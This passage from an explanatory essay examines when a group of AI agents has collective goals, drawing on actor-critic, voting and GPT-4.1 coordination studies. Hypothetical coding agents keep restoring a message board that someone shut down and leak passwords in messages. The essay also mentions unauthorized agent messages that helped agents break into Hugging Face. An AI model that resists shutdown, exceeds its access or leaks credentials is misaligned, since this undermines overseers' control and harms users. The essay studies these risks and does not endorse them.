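On another view, a group has goals if attributing them helps us predict its behavior, whatever its history or internal states. Daniel Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if we can usefully predict a wide range of its behavior by treating it as one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies this approach to groups. It would be odd to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony predicts its behavior well. The report also gives a hypothetical example in which moderation bots together shift the political views of a site's users, although each bot only increases engagement or filters out unwanted posts. In early 2025, its researchers knew of no collective agency among agents built on language models.

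Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, make this view precise. They compare a detailed model of the individual agents with a simpler model that replaces several of them with one agent. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model gives the right results, including after someone intervenes to change the situation.

Their main example is an *actor-critic* program. The critic predicts the reward for each action and tries to make its predictions accurate. The actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part maximizes the reward itself. Suppose action $a$ leads to state 1 with probability $s_a$ and otherwise to state 0, and the probability of a reward is $r_1$ in state 1 and $r_0$ in state 0. An accurate critic predicts

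$$q(a)=(1-s_a)\,r_0+s_a\,r_1.$$

If $s_A=0.9$, $s_B=0.2$, $r_0=0.1$ and $r_1=0.8$, the predictions are 0.73 for action A and 0.24 for action B, so the actor chooses A. If we swap the two reward probabilities and the critic adjusts, the predictions become 0.17 and 0.66, and the actor switches to B. A single agent that maximized the reward would make the same choices, so the pair has the reward as its goal.

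A shared reward doesn't guarantee a shared goal in this sense. In another of their examples, two agents get 2 points if both choose option 1, 1 point if both choose option 0, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. So the pair isn't a collective agent if each member just makes its best response to the other. It would be one if each member chose its part of the best joint plan and expected the other to do the same.

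How a group combines its members' choices also matters. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. When the median vote decided, their predictions had 89% less error than a baseline that assumed no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the predictions were 9% worse than the baseline. The citizens were the same in both cases. (A random choice is hard for any model to predict, so the failure doesn't depend only on a lack of group agency.)

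On this view, any behavior is ideal for a trivial goal that every outcome satisfies equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes in at least some circumstances. They prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' policies never respond to changes elsewhere, provided that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group acts. So although the predictive view leaves out history, it shares Pettit's requirement that behavior change in at least some circumstances.

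### Goals that arise as byproducts

A group can also have a goal that nothing selected for. Suppose training makes the coding agents good at repairing whatever blocks their work. After release, someone shuts down the message board to save money. The agents restart it. When that stops working, they rebuild it in a shared file, and when they lose access to the file, they ask a user to restore it. Nobody shut down the board during training, so keeping it running despite a shutdown can't have affected the reward. By Pettit's test of flexible means, the team now has the goal of keeping its board, and by Sober's definitions that goal is a byproduct of a general habit of repair. If later training rewarded teams for keeping their boards, the goal would be a co-opted byproduct.

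*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* raises a similar possibility, in which agents come to rely on one another and the group then preserves itself to achieve its other goals, even though no single agent would do so.

History and present organization can therefore come apart in both directions:

| | Fixed response | Changes its means |
|---|---|---|
| Training selected for the effect | Agents post warnings to the board even when it is offline | Agents move their warnings to shared files |
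| The effect is a byproduct | Agents end every message with a useless sign-off | Agents restore the board after a kind of shutdown that never occurred in training |

An experiment on language models shows how much organization can change without any selection. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a game in which each agent guesses a number and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 500 and all ten guess 40, the total is too low. If they all then guess 60, it is too high, so they do better if they react differently from one another.

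Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second added a persona for each agent, and the third also told the agents to think about what the others might do. Only groups with the third prompt showed both stable differences between agents and contributions that complemented one another in reaching the target. The weights stayed fixed, so success in the game can't have selected for this organization. The overall success rate also didn't differ significantly between the prompts.

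The prompts told the agents to aim for the target, so the goal itself was not a byproduct. Riedl measured statistical patterns in the guesses, which are weaker evidence of a group goal than a test under changed circumstances would be. He warns against reading sophisticated cognition into these patterns.

### What each diagnosis predicts

Three explanations of the coding team's warnings lead to different predictions. Training may have selected for the warnings as a fixed response. They may be a byproduct of keeping private notes, if the same weights produce both an agent's notes to itself and its messages to others. Or the team may have the goal of keeping its agents off broken code, however that goal arose.

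| Change | Selected for, fixed response | Byproduct of note-keeping | Group goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues, but the warnings no longer help and take time | Warnings fade | Warnings can last while notes still pay | The team may look for cheaper ways to warn, until training weakens the goal |
| New teams train without private notes | Warnings still spread | Warnings don't spread | Depends on how the goal arose |
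| The developer freezes the weights and takes the board offline | Warnings stop getting through | Warnings stop getting through | The team finds another way to warn |

The first test works best if the developer watches how behavior changes during training, because enough updates may remove a goal as well as a fixed response. If she penalizes only messages on the board and the reward still depends on avoiding broken code, a team with the goal should quickly move its warnings to another channel. A team with a fixed response could also switch channels, but only after training had slowly favored the change.

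In the second test, the notes have to be missing from the start of training, because removing them afterwards would not test how the warnings came to spread. If the warnings don't spread, they may still be useful, but only to agents that keep notes.

The last test also takes the board offline because freezing the weights alone would preserve all three kinds of behavior. Suppose agents build on broken code in 5% of tasks when the board works and in 40% when they get no warnings. If the figure is 39% with the board offline, posting was probably a fixed response. If it is 8%, the team has found another way to avoid building on broken code. The developer should choose a failure that never occurred in training, because a team may have learned a separate fixed response to each familiar one.

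*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently, which is a reason for caution about calling a frozen team an agent. A thermostat fails this test because it would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because the designers would have built it differently had they known. For the same reason, the paper counts the process of training a reinforcement-learning policy as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy that results. A frozen team of language-model agents could still pass the test, at least for changes it can find out about, because its members can read that the board is offline and change their plans without any change to their weights.

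### Harmful and durable byproducts

Whether a behavior was selected for or spread as a byproduct doesn't affect how much damage it does. If language models acting as sellers keep prices high only because of what they learned from text, their customers still pay the higher prices. The unauthorized messages between OpenAI's agents may also have begun as a byproduct, but they helped the agents break into Hugging Face.

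Byproducts can also outlast behaviors that training selected for. Suppose private notes raise the coding team's reward by 0.10, while a habit of copying passwords into messages lowers it by 0.02. If the same weights produce both behaviors and training can't separate them, training will favor the pair, and the leaks will continue as long as the notes add more reward than the leaks remove. The warnings, which training did select for, could disappear much sooner if they only wasted time under a new reward.
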